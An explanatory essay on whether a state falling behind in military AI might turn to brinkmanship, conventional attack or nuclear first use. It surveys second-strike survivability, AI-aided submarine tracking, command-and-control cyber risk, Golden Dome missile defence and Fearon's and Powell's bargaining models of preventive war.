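# How a state falling behind in military AI might escalate: brinkmanship, conventional attack and nuclear first use

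## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

The leaders of a state that is falling behind in military artificial intelligence (AI) may expect a rival's AI to leave their country defenceless. They might then have to decide whether to run serious risks or use force. Recent writing on this problem in nuclear strategy and international relations is mostly about the United States and China. The reasoning is older and draws on theories of bargaining, declining powers and nuclear threats.

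Suppose the leader of a nuclear-armed country reads an intelligence assessment that a rival's AI is improving fast. The analysts think that in two or three years it may allow the rival to locate most of the country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, disrupt the communications that would carry an order to fire, and outmatch the country's army and air force in any conventional war. None of this is certain, and the country's missiles still work today. What can the leader do, and when would the leader use force?

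The lagging state is the country that is behind in militarily useful AI or expects to fall behind, and the leading state is its rival. Many of the options open to the lagging state's leader involve no violence, such as spending more on AI, copying or stealing the rival's, building more missiles and hiding them better, or seeking an agreement. The leader can also choose deliberate escalation, which means intentionally raising the level of risk or violence. One form is brinkmanship, in which a government raises a shared risk of disaster so that the other side backs down first. Another is a conventional attack, perhaps on the data centres that train the rival's models or on disputed territory. A third is nuclear first use, which means being the first side in a conflict to use a nuclear weapon, on any scale.

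Specialists disagree about how real the danger is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) sets out several of the main positions on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that nuclear-armed rivals will stay vulnerable to each other whatever AI does, so even a state with a huge AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Karl Mueller argues that leaders who fear a rival is close to being able to disarm them could attack because of that fear, even if the ability is a technical fantasy. Miles Brundage similarly worries about an "imperative to strike first". Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got.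 Fearon and Mueller could both be right, in which case a state might start a war because it overestimated its rival's technology.

### Deterrence and second strike

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from doing something by making it expect that the action won't be worth it. A defender can try to convince an attacker that the attack would fail, for instance by hardening or hiding the target. This is called deterrence by denial. The defender can also threaten retaliation that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could do it good, which is called deterrence by punishment. Large nuclear powers deter each other mainly by punishment, because no country has a defence that could stop a large missile attack.

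A threat to retaliate is credible only if the weapons can survive the opponent's first strike. A state has second-strike capability when its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. States get it by putting missiles on submarines, moving launchers by road or rail, burying missiles in hardened silos, or having a great many of them. These forces must be able to survive a disarming first strike, which aims to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them.

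Such a strike would have to be almost perfect, and the attacker would need to be confident of that in advance. If a hypothetical state had 600 warheads, even an extraordinarily successful attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 30. If missile defences then stopped half of those, the remaining 15 could devastate 15 cities. The defender is vulnerable too, because it could use its surviving warheads only if a commander with the authority to fire them was still alive and had working communications to pass on the order.

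When both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can launch a large-scale attack on the other's homeland without inviting its own destruction. Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes survivable second-strike forces as one of the structural pillars of this condition, known as mutual assured destruction. AI matters here because these forces survive largely by hiding and moving. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) writes that until recently militaries could not reliably track mobile targets, including submarines and many missiles, but that AI and better sensors now help find them. It is much harder to determine whether this makes a disarming strike feasible.

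### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant line. Strategists distinguish three types by intent, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 included all of them. Deliberate escalation is meant to raise the stakes, as President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba was. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or commanders intend an act but misjudge how the other side will see it. American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo and that its captain might take the explosions for an attack. Accidental escalation comes from events that nobody ordered, such as a malfunction, a false alarm or a navigation error. At the height of the crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into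 Soviet airspace because its pilot got lost.

The lagging state's problem is one of deliberate escalation because it concerns what leaders would choose to do and why. In practice, the types of escalation mix, as they do in brinkmanship. A government may deliberately put its nuclear forces on alert to frighten a rival, but the alert frightens the rival partly because it makes accidents and misreadings more likely.

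### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack is one a state makes because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later. In June 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it had begun operating. Israel's government feared what Iraq might be able to do with the reactor years later, although no Iraqi attack was on the way.

A pre-emptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes its rival is about to strike. The usual example, also Israeli, is the attack of 5 June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack, but many of Israel's leaders acted in the belief that war was days away.

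Pre-emption and prevention differ mostly in time. A government considering pre-emption believes it has days or hours, and a reliable sign that its rival is standing down would remove its reason to attack. A government considering prevention may have years to try something else, but the end of a particular crisis would not remove its motive, because it fears a trend. A lagging state's motive is preventive at first. It could become pre-emptive in a crisis if its leaders came to think that the leading state could already disarm them and was preparing to do so.

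Many writers use "pre-emptive" both for attacks made because an enemy is about to strike and for attacks made to avoid a future loss of power. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 did so when it proposed to act "preemptively" against threats whose time and place were still uncertain, and some writing about AI does the same. In any given text, it matters which of these reasons the author has in mind.

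### Who is ahead in late 2026

The United States leads China by months in frontier AI models, the most capable ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

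More recent figures compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, whose parameters companies don't release. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier on the same index by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models take to reach scores the frontier reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures are only a rough measure of the national gap, because American companies also release open-weight models, such as Ergo, and some Chinese models are closed.

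The gap looks even smaller when measured by test scores. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of just 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. This can be consistent with a lag of a few months, which may be worth only a few points on a test. But both kinds of measure depend largely on models that outsiders can examine. The leading companies also have unreleased models, so the true gap may be wider than the public one, and a foreign government has to guess by how much.

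The current size of the gap may matter less to a lagging state than whether it is growing or shrinking. The main new evidence on this concerns a single company, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research there. It interviewed about fifteen employees, reviewed internal data on test results, computing power and staffing, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

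That figure is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Other reasonable analyses yield anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than those of its competitors. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence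 comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work such as war.

If frontier AI improves faster, a lagging state falls further behind in capability even if its delay in months stays the same. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on its index. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same four months would correspond to about 16 points. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, within a year. A rival government that took this at face value would think it had months to act. But the public record does not yet show the leader pulling away. Moonshot's 93-day lag in December is shorter than the average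 on either of Epoch AI's measures, and followers can also use AI to speed up their research.

### From a lead in models to a lead in weapons

Before a military can use a better AI model for anything important, engineers have to run it on secure networks, connect it to sensors and weapons, and test it against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Commanders then have to change plans and training to make use of it. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the military effects of AI "run through organizations", and that armed forces absorb new technology so slowly that their capabilities will remain in flux for years rather than months. Citing the scholar Jeffrey Ding, Modern War Institute similarly argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a country's skill at absorbing them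 often mattered more than having invented them. A military that gains a lead may also lose it. Bracken expects rivals to copy or counter each advance.

This is probably the best reason for a lagging state not to panic over a test score. It is weaker for capabilities that are mainly software, such as finding and exploiting flaws in a rival's computer networks, because a model needs little further work to become a weapon. It also mostly leaves open how AI might change the pace of military engineering.

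Governments may struggle to detect any of this. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters over the following weeks, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe the result. A breakthrough in AI will leave no comparable trace, Modern War Institute points out. A lagging state could therefore miss a real threat, or act on one that does not exist.

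### The nuclear setting

The rivalry in AI is growing while no treaty limits the largest nuclear arsenals. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that the two governments' official data declarations ended with it, so outside estimates are now less certain. They put Russia's stockpile of usable warheads at about 4,400 in January 2026 and China's at about 620, up from around 600 a year earlier. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) estimated the American stockpile at about 3,700 in January 2025, and Kristensen and Korda judge that it stayed fairly stable through that year. The United States and Russia each have around 1,770 warheads deployed, according to 2026 estimates cited in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing*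 (2026), and Russia has about ten times as many non-strategic warheads, usually meaning shorter-range weapons, as the United States. Kristensen and Korda think that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads and that it normally keeps nearly all the rest in storage, although it has more intercontinental missile launchers than either of the others and its arsenal is still growing. China could lose far fewer warheads than the other two before its ability to retaliate came into doubt.

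## What an AI lead could threaten

The leaders of a lagging state could fear that their armed forces will become too weak to win a war, even if their nuclear weapons still protect the country from invasion. They could also fear that the nuclear weapons will stop protecting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the first outcome "subnuclear dominance", in which the leading state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. The paper's examples of weapons that might achieve this are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. The second outcome, a "strategic monopoly", would cancel the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leading state's will. It could come from sensors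 that reveal submarines and mobile missile launchers, or from a missile defence that stops retaliation.

A state facing subnuclear dominance could still make nuclear threats, but other governments would believe them only if the interests at stake were vital enough for the state to risk its own destruction. A state facing a strategic monopoly could not credibly make even those threats. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on any rival, including a nuclear-armed one, so it probably requires a strategic monopoly.

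Hendrycks and colleagues add that some superweapons may be impossible to foresee, because superintelligence would speed up all military invention. James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, replies that no policy can protect against a technology if people are free to imagine it doing anything the laws of physics allow. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do, which requires examining each possible threat separately.

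### Conventional forces

AI could help an army find targets faster, hit them more accurately, fly very large numbers of drones and break into the networks its enemy depends on. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a country with AGI setting the equivalent of a nation of geniuses to work on hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons.

New weapons take time to build and deploy, so Fearon suspects that the largest advantage would go to whichever country used AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which depends on politics and organisation as well as technology. He also guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance would expose them. A weaker side can disperse its forces, put missiles on mobile launchers and build spare communications. Fearon's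 one important exception is a case where only one side's AI could remove every intrusion from its own networks while disabling the enemy's. That side's conventional forces could gain a great deal, at least for a time, though he does not know whether this is realistic.

Conventional superiority has not let strong states dictate to weak nuclear ones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic resources, but still have little ability to make it do things it does not want to do.

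Nuclear weapons protect a country much less outside its own territory. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win proxy wars and to start more of them. They argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its territory but probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon thinks that early users of AI might seize or hold "marginal territory", even against a nuclear-armed opponent.

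But governments disagree about what is marginal. An American lead that put Taiwan permanently beyond China's reach would count as subnuclear dominance, but the Chinese government regards the island as part of China. The cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is also hard to classify. It is not a nuclear weapon, but a government whose power, water and hospitals had all failed at once might well consider nuclear retaliation.

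### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

A disarming first strike would have to destroy missile silos, mobile launchers and submarines at nearly the same time. The silos' locations are known, so the strike depends mostly on finding the launchers and submarines. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to part of this work. American satellites and listening posts probably already collect more data than analysts can read, and AI could use it to narrow down where a launcher might be hiding. At sea, AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, perhaps with help from underwater drones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI whom Goldstein and Salib cite, goes further and predicts that superintelligent AI will find nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

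In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead could make a disarming strike practical. The attacker would have to prevent the victim from launching on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. It would also have to destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented states from doing this. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by automating most of the design, testing and paperwork. The leading state could then afford several huge projects at once, including satellites to search the oceans, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.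 More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo.

The lagging state could build more silos and submarines, but each one might cost more to build than the leading state would spend to defeat it. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to reach this position.

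Pimpale's evidence on how far AI could cut costs includes the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this is mental work, but even if AI did all of it for free, production costs, the other 31 to 51 per cent, would remain, and total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would require production costs to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent too. Pimpale expects large savings there because many components are expensive mainly to design and test. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

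The argument also depends on the lagging state's costs staying high. A country a few months behind in AI would get similar savings a few months later, a short delay for a satellite programme. Pimpale accepts that a small lead would make the task harder, but expects that a lead may widen as AI speeds up its own development. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic makes this more plausible, and perhaps also suggests that the software involved could be ready before the mid-2030s. The finding doesn't show that hardware could be launched and tested sooner, and Pimpale concedes that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

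#### Fearon's objections

Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed. But he doubts that any leader could be confident enough in one, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse them.

If a state has six submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the attacker will destroy all six only about 74 per cent of the time. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so a one-in-four chance of missing at least one is an enormous risk. The chances might not be independent, because a single good method of detection could reveal every submarine. The attack would then depend entirely on that method, and if it failed, most of the submarines might survive.

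Fearon also argues that AI cannot predict a truly random choice. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the result before the order goes out. The same would be true of a launcher's next hiding place if it were chosen at random. But randomness helps much less if the attacker can see the launcher move and keep watching it.

Decoys also make observation harder. The defender can build vehicles that look and behave like launchers, and the attacker must follow every convincing fake and perhaps destroy it. Lalwani adds that some useful defences are very simple, such as netting over roads. A state can use them without matching its rival's AI.

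A government that no longer trusted its missiles could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Fearon mentions hiding them on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the rival's country, and asks why a state could not smuggle in a small nuclear device if traffickers can smuggle in huge volumes of drugs. An attacker would find it very hard to be sure that it had found every weapon. But hiding weapons would be a dangerous way to restore deterrence, because a hidden weapon deters only if the rival suspects that it exists, and finding one during a crisis might start a war.

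#### Is the search computationally impossible?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes the stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that computers cannot combine data from many sensors into one accurate picture (sensor fusion) reliably enough for a disarming strike. Lin (2025) separates two lines of reasoning in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

One problem is bad data, since sensors fail and enemies plant false information. To make sense of unreliable reports, an analyst or a computer needs a theory of which ones to ignore, but any further data collected to test that theory may be unreliable too. Geist said in a radio interview carried by KBIA (2023) that buying a bigger computer does not supply missing knowledge.

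The other comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires as it grows. Many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings. More readings rule some of them out but also make the calculation larger. The computing power needed can grow faster than anyone can supply it, so the answer might come too late for a commander to use.

Lin admires the book but identifies two limits to the complexity argument. The argument applies to the worst possible case, and real battlefields may be easier. Computers can also often find an approximate answer to a problem they cannot solve exactly. Both limits help the attacker less in a disarming strike than elsewhere, because the defender is trying to create hard cases and an approximate answer that misses one submarine may be a disaster.

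Even so, the complexity argument does not show that a disarming strike is impossible. Complexity results describe how a problem gets harder as it grows, and they generally rest on unproved assumptions about which problems have no fast solution. They cannot establish that a computer could not find one particular country's few submarines. Winter-Levy thinks the technical problems are very hard, but says he is not sure he would go as far as Geist. The argument from bad data seems stronger, because it does not depend on how good the computer is. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) had already drawn attention to AI's uses in deception, writing that technologies of misdirection seemed to be defeating the hope of an all-seeing view of the battlefield.

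#### Speed and the meaning of success

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a conclusion between Pimpale's and Geist's. They expect AI to improve the search for submarines and launchers, but they also expect defenders to respond, so a secure second strike probably survives. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Keeping a second strike secure depends on defenders adapting in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the American navy became good at tracking them, although never good enough for a disarming strike.

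Winter-Levy thinks the key issue is whether AI produces military advantages faster than the threatened state can respond. Some advances would also be much easier to see than others. A rival could watch the leading state deploy sensors across the sea, but might not notice a sudden, large improvement in the software that state uses to analyze data it already collects.

Experts also disagree about how successful a first strike would have to be. Many academic strategists think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal would achieve nothing useful, since the rest could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long placed some value on "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy calls this a political rather than a technological question. That is uncomfortable for a lagging state, whose safety depends partly on how much damage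 another country's leader would accept.

### Command and control

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. In the United States, more than 150 systems support nuclear command and control, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network, and the hardest to assess. AI could find flaws in software, disable warning systems or interrupt orders. It could also help locate mobile and airborne command posts. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a launch-on-warning system outright, but might confuse or delay its operators.

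Delay would be useful only if the attacker could destroy the weapons before the system recovered. Fearon points out that disabling communications is temporary, so an attacker would have to follow it with physical attacks or the overthrow of the government. Cyberattack therefore can't replace the other parts of a disarming strike, only add to them. It is also risky because the attacker's software would probably have to sit inside the victim's network for a long time to be ready at the right moment. If the victim found it, it could look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

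Some defences are old-fashioned, such as cutting nuclear networks off from other computers, running several independent systems on different software, and using printed tables of random codes. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Retaliation may not require a living leader. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leadership was killed.

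A state worried about AI could protect its ability to retaliate by copying these arrangements or letting more officers order a launch. Such measures would make its nuclear weapons easier to fire, and Goldstein and Salib warn that they would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

AI could probably threaten command and control sooner than it could threaten submarines, since attacking command and control would require few new factories or satellites. The lagging state would also get less warning. But nobody outside the governments concerned knows how vulnerable these networks are, and AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws.

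### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Missile defence could make an imperfect first strike good enough by stopping the missiles that survived it. The attacker would have to detect the retaliatory launches, track perhaps hundreds of objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them, all in under 30 minutes.

Current American defences could not do this against a large attack. Pimpale puts them at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If each attempt is independent, firing four interceptors at a warhead gives about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. At that rate the 44 interceptors would cover only 11 warheads, with a more than one-in-three chance that at least one got through.

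President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. He originally said it would cost $175 billion and expected it to be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029 (AP, 2026). Its most disputed part is a set of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). The constellation does not yet exist and could require thousands of interceptors (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026).

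The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system of this kind could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimate was for an illustrative design, not the administration's own plan. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that interceptors in space account for more than half of that cost, and that the government had budgeted $185 billion. A Space Force general objected that outside estimates simply multiply the cost of older systems (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). The budget office also concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm even the completed system and that some missiles would hit their targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, reject the project on both technical and financial grounds.

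AI could improve missile defence by predicting where missiles are going, telling warheads from decoys and helping engineers design lighter interceptors. Winter-Levy notes that the software would need good data about enemy decoys, which rivals have strong reasons to hide. They could also stage deceptive missile tests so that an American system was trained on misleading data.

Pimpale relies more on AI making interceptors cheap. In an illustrative example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending contest. If AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, the defender wins. But Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make an interceptor as expensive as the missile, and a defender usually needs several interceptors for each missile. Basing interceptors on satellites makes the ratio worse, because satellites circle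 the Earth and most would be out of range at any given moment.

The lagging state could respond to a missile defence with more missiles, cheap decoys, manoeuvring hypersonic weapons or attacks on the satellites the defence relies on. It could also bypass the defence, as Russia intends to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel thousands of miles. Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike.

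All this may reassure Chinese planners less than it should reassure Russian ones. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the system as a defence against rogue attacks and decapitation, meaning an attack on the national leadership. But a system designed for small attacks, which 600 warheads would easily overwhelm, might stop most of the 30 that survived a first strike. The budget office's conclusion about overwhelming the system applies to an adversary with a large arsenal. A planner worried about a disarming strike also has to consider whether the few surviving warheads would get through.

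### Whether a leader might trust a simulation

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all place great weight on the fact that nobody can test a disarming strike. This might not discourage a leader if a computer model had simulated the attack a million times and predicted success.

Governments already trust simulations in nuclear matters. For more than three decades after 1992, the United States certified its warheads without exploding any. An attacker could also test parts of its plan, for example by checking an AI system's estimates of submarine locations against where the submarines later appeared. A few years of correct estimates would impress most leaders. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by Daryl Kimball, warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, although AI systems often sound confident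 when they are wrong.

The comparison with warheads is weaker than it looks, because American scientists could check their simulations against data from more than a thousand real nuclear explosions, while nobody has any data from a disarming strike. Tracking submarines successfully in peacetime would not show whether they could still be tracked after the defender had gone on alert and begun using secret countermeasures. Lin observes that the defender has an advantage because it can test countermeasures on its own forces, which it understands better than the attacker does. Fearon argues that without real outcomes for comparison, it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's forecast was better than a human's or just more misleading.

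Untestability therefore restrains leaders only if they or their advisers understand it. In peacetime, that would probably be enough to prevent a first strike, because a leading state can wait and has little reason to risk its cities. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. In a severe crisis, a leader might weigh an uncertain first strike against the risk of being hit first, and the same simulation could then seem much more persuasive. Fearon also thinks such mutual fear is more likely to cause a first strike than a calculated decision to exploit an advantage.

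### Acting on an unfounded fear

Neither state can test a disarming strike, so the lagging state cannot be sure that one would fail. Its leaders may fear a strike even if they think it would probably fail. If they put its chance of success at one in ten, their rival would be reckless to attack, but few governments would ignore a one-in-ten chance of losing their nuclear deterrent. John Shanahan, a retired American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI systems able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

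Pimpale expects that, before anyone finishes the large military projects, such doubts will lead rivals to expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and consider attacking the AI industry.

Russia has already reacted to missile defence in roughly this way. Fearon writes that Russian concern about American defences, and about America's 2002 withdrawal from the treaty limiting them, appears to have contributed to the development of weapons such as Poseidon. The United States still has only about one interceptor for every 40 warheads that Russia deploys.

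## Why a state losing ground may prefer to fight early

Fear of a stronger rival does not by itself explain an attack. War harms both sides, so both would do better if they agreed, without fighting, on roughly the outcome a war would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines what stops governments from making such deals, and explains how a state that expects to grow weaker could have a rational motive to fight anyway.

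### Why bargaining can fail

Fearon's example is a dispute over $100. Either side can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, $50 minus the $20 cost. Both sides do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30, whether it is even or as unequal as $69 to $31.

Fearon considers three reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach the deal. The stakes might be impossible to divide, though he thinks states can usually offer side payments or trade one issue for another. Each side might also have reasons to hide what it knows about its own strength, or to bluff. Finally, there might be a commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to refrain from exploiting that strength.

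Hidden information contributed to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Russian leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack and refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Japanese leaders had much better intelligence, but they could not correct Russia's mistake. The Russians would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI-driven cyberweapon creates the same problem because a government that proves it can enter a rival's networks also shows the rival which flaws to repair.

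A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. It arises when the balance of power is expected to shift. A large gap in power does not create the problem, because a weak state can accept a poor deal that reflects its weakness. The lagging state might be content with today's terms if they lasted, but once the leading state is stronger, it will demand more and the lagging state will have to give way. The leading state might sincerely want to promise restraint to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable, but no court or police force could hold it to the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it need not expect an invasion.

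The declining state would lose this reason to fight early if it could commit itself to fighting later rather than giving way, because its bargaining position would then hold. A secure second-strike capability provides something like this commitment when the state's survival is at stake, but less so when the dispute is over territory.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. The rising state can make concessions now and promise more for later, but its rival won't believe a promise that would leave the rising state with less than it could then get by fighting. If everything the rising state can credibly offer is worth less to the declining state than a war today, the declining state fights. This happens when power shifts in one step by more than the bargaining surplus, the total value the two sides save by avoiding war. Speed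 matters as well as size, because the rising state can compensate its rival bit by bit for a slow decline, but a sudden one may leave too little time.

Things that rivals might trade can also be sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. Advanced chips could pose a similar problem in a bargain over AI, because receiving them may put a state in a better position to demand more. But Powell shows that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes when a single concession shifts power sharply, as ceding a mountain pass might, or perhaps supplying enough computing power to cross some threshold in AI.

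### A simplified model

These quantities can be combined in a simplified version of Fearon's model, using purely illustrative numbers. A payoff of 1 means winning everything in dispute, 0 means losing all of it, and every payoff is an average over time. If the lagging state fights now, it can expect to win a share *p*, minus losses of *c* from the war itself. If it waits, its power falls by *d*. Its leader gives a weight of *b*, between 0 and 1, to the time after the fall and 1 − *b* to the time before it.

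Fighting now yields *p* − *c*. Waiting yields at most 1 until the shift happens, and only if the leading state concedes everything to keep the peace. After that, the leading state need offer only what the lagging state could get from a war in its weakened condition, *p* − *d* − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. The lagging state therefore attacks when

*p* − *c* > (1 − *b*) + *b* × max(0, *p* − *d* − *c*),

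where "max" means the larger of the two values.

Suppose that *p* is 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9. Fighting yields 0.4. Waiting yields 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.4 − *d*), or 0.46 − 0.9*d*. Waiting is therefore worse than fighting once *d* exceeds about 0.07. The lagging state would go to war to prevent its expected share from a future war from falling from 50 per cent to 43 per cent.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different thresholds:

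| Case | Loss of power that triggers an attack |
|---|---|
| Starting case (*p* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1, *b* = 0.9) | More than 0.07 |
| War costs three times as much (*c* = 0.3) | More than 0.09 |
| The shift comes later (*b* = 0.7) | More than 0.26 |
| The lagging state keeps what peace saves | More than 0.27 |
| War has a nuclear-scale cost (*c* = 0.6) | No loss is large enough |

The threshold of 0.07 depends heavily on the assumption that the leading state makes all the demands after the shift and takes the whole benefit of avoiding war. If the lagging state received that benefit instead, and the leading state also lost 0.1 from war, the lagging state's power would have to fall about four times as far to make an attack worthwhile. A later decline also raises the threshold, because a lagging state that expects many good years first has more to lose by fighting now.

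Tripling the damage from war makes surprisingly little difference. A state that would suffer badly in a war is also easier to coerce later, so greater damage makes both fighting and waiting worse. But once the damage passes 0.4, the lagging state never attacks, because fighting yields less than the 0.1 it gets from waiting even if it loses everything afterwards.

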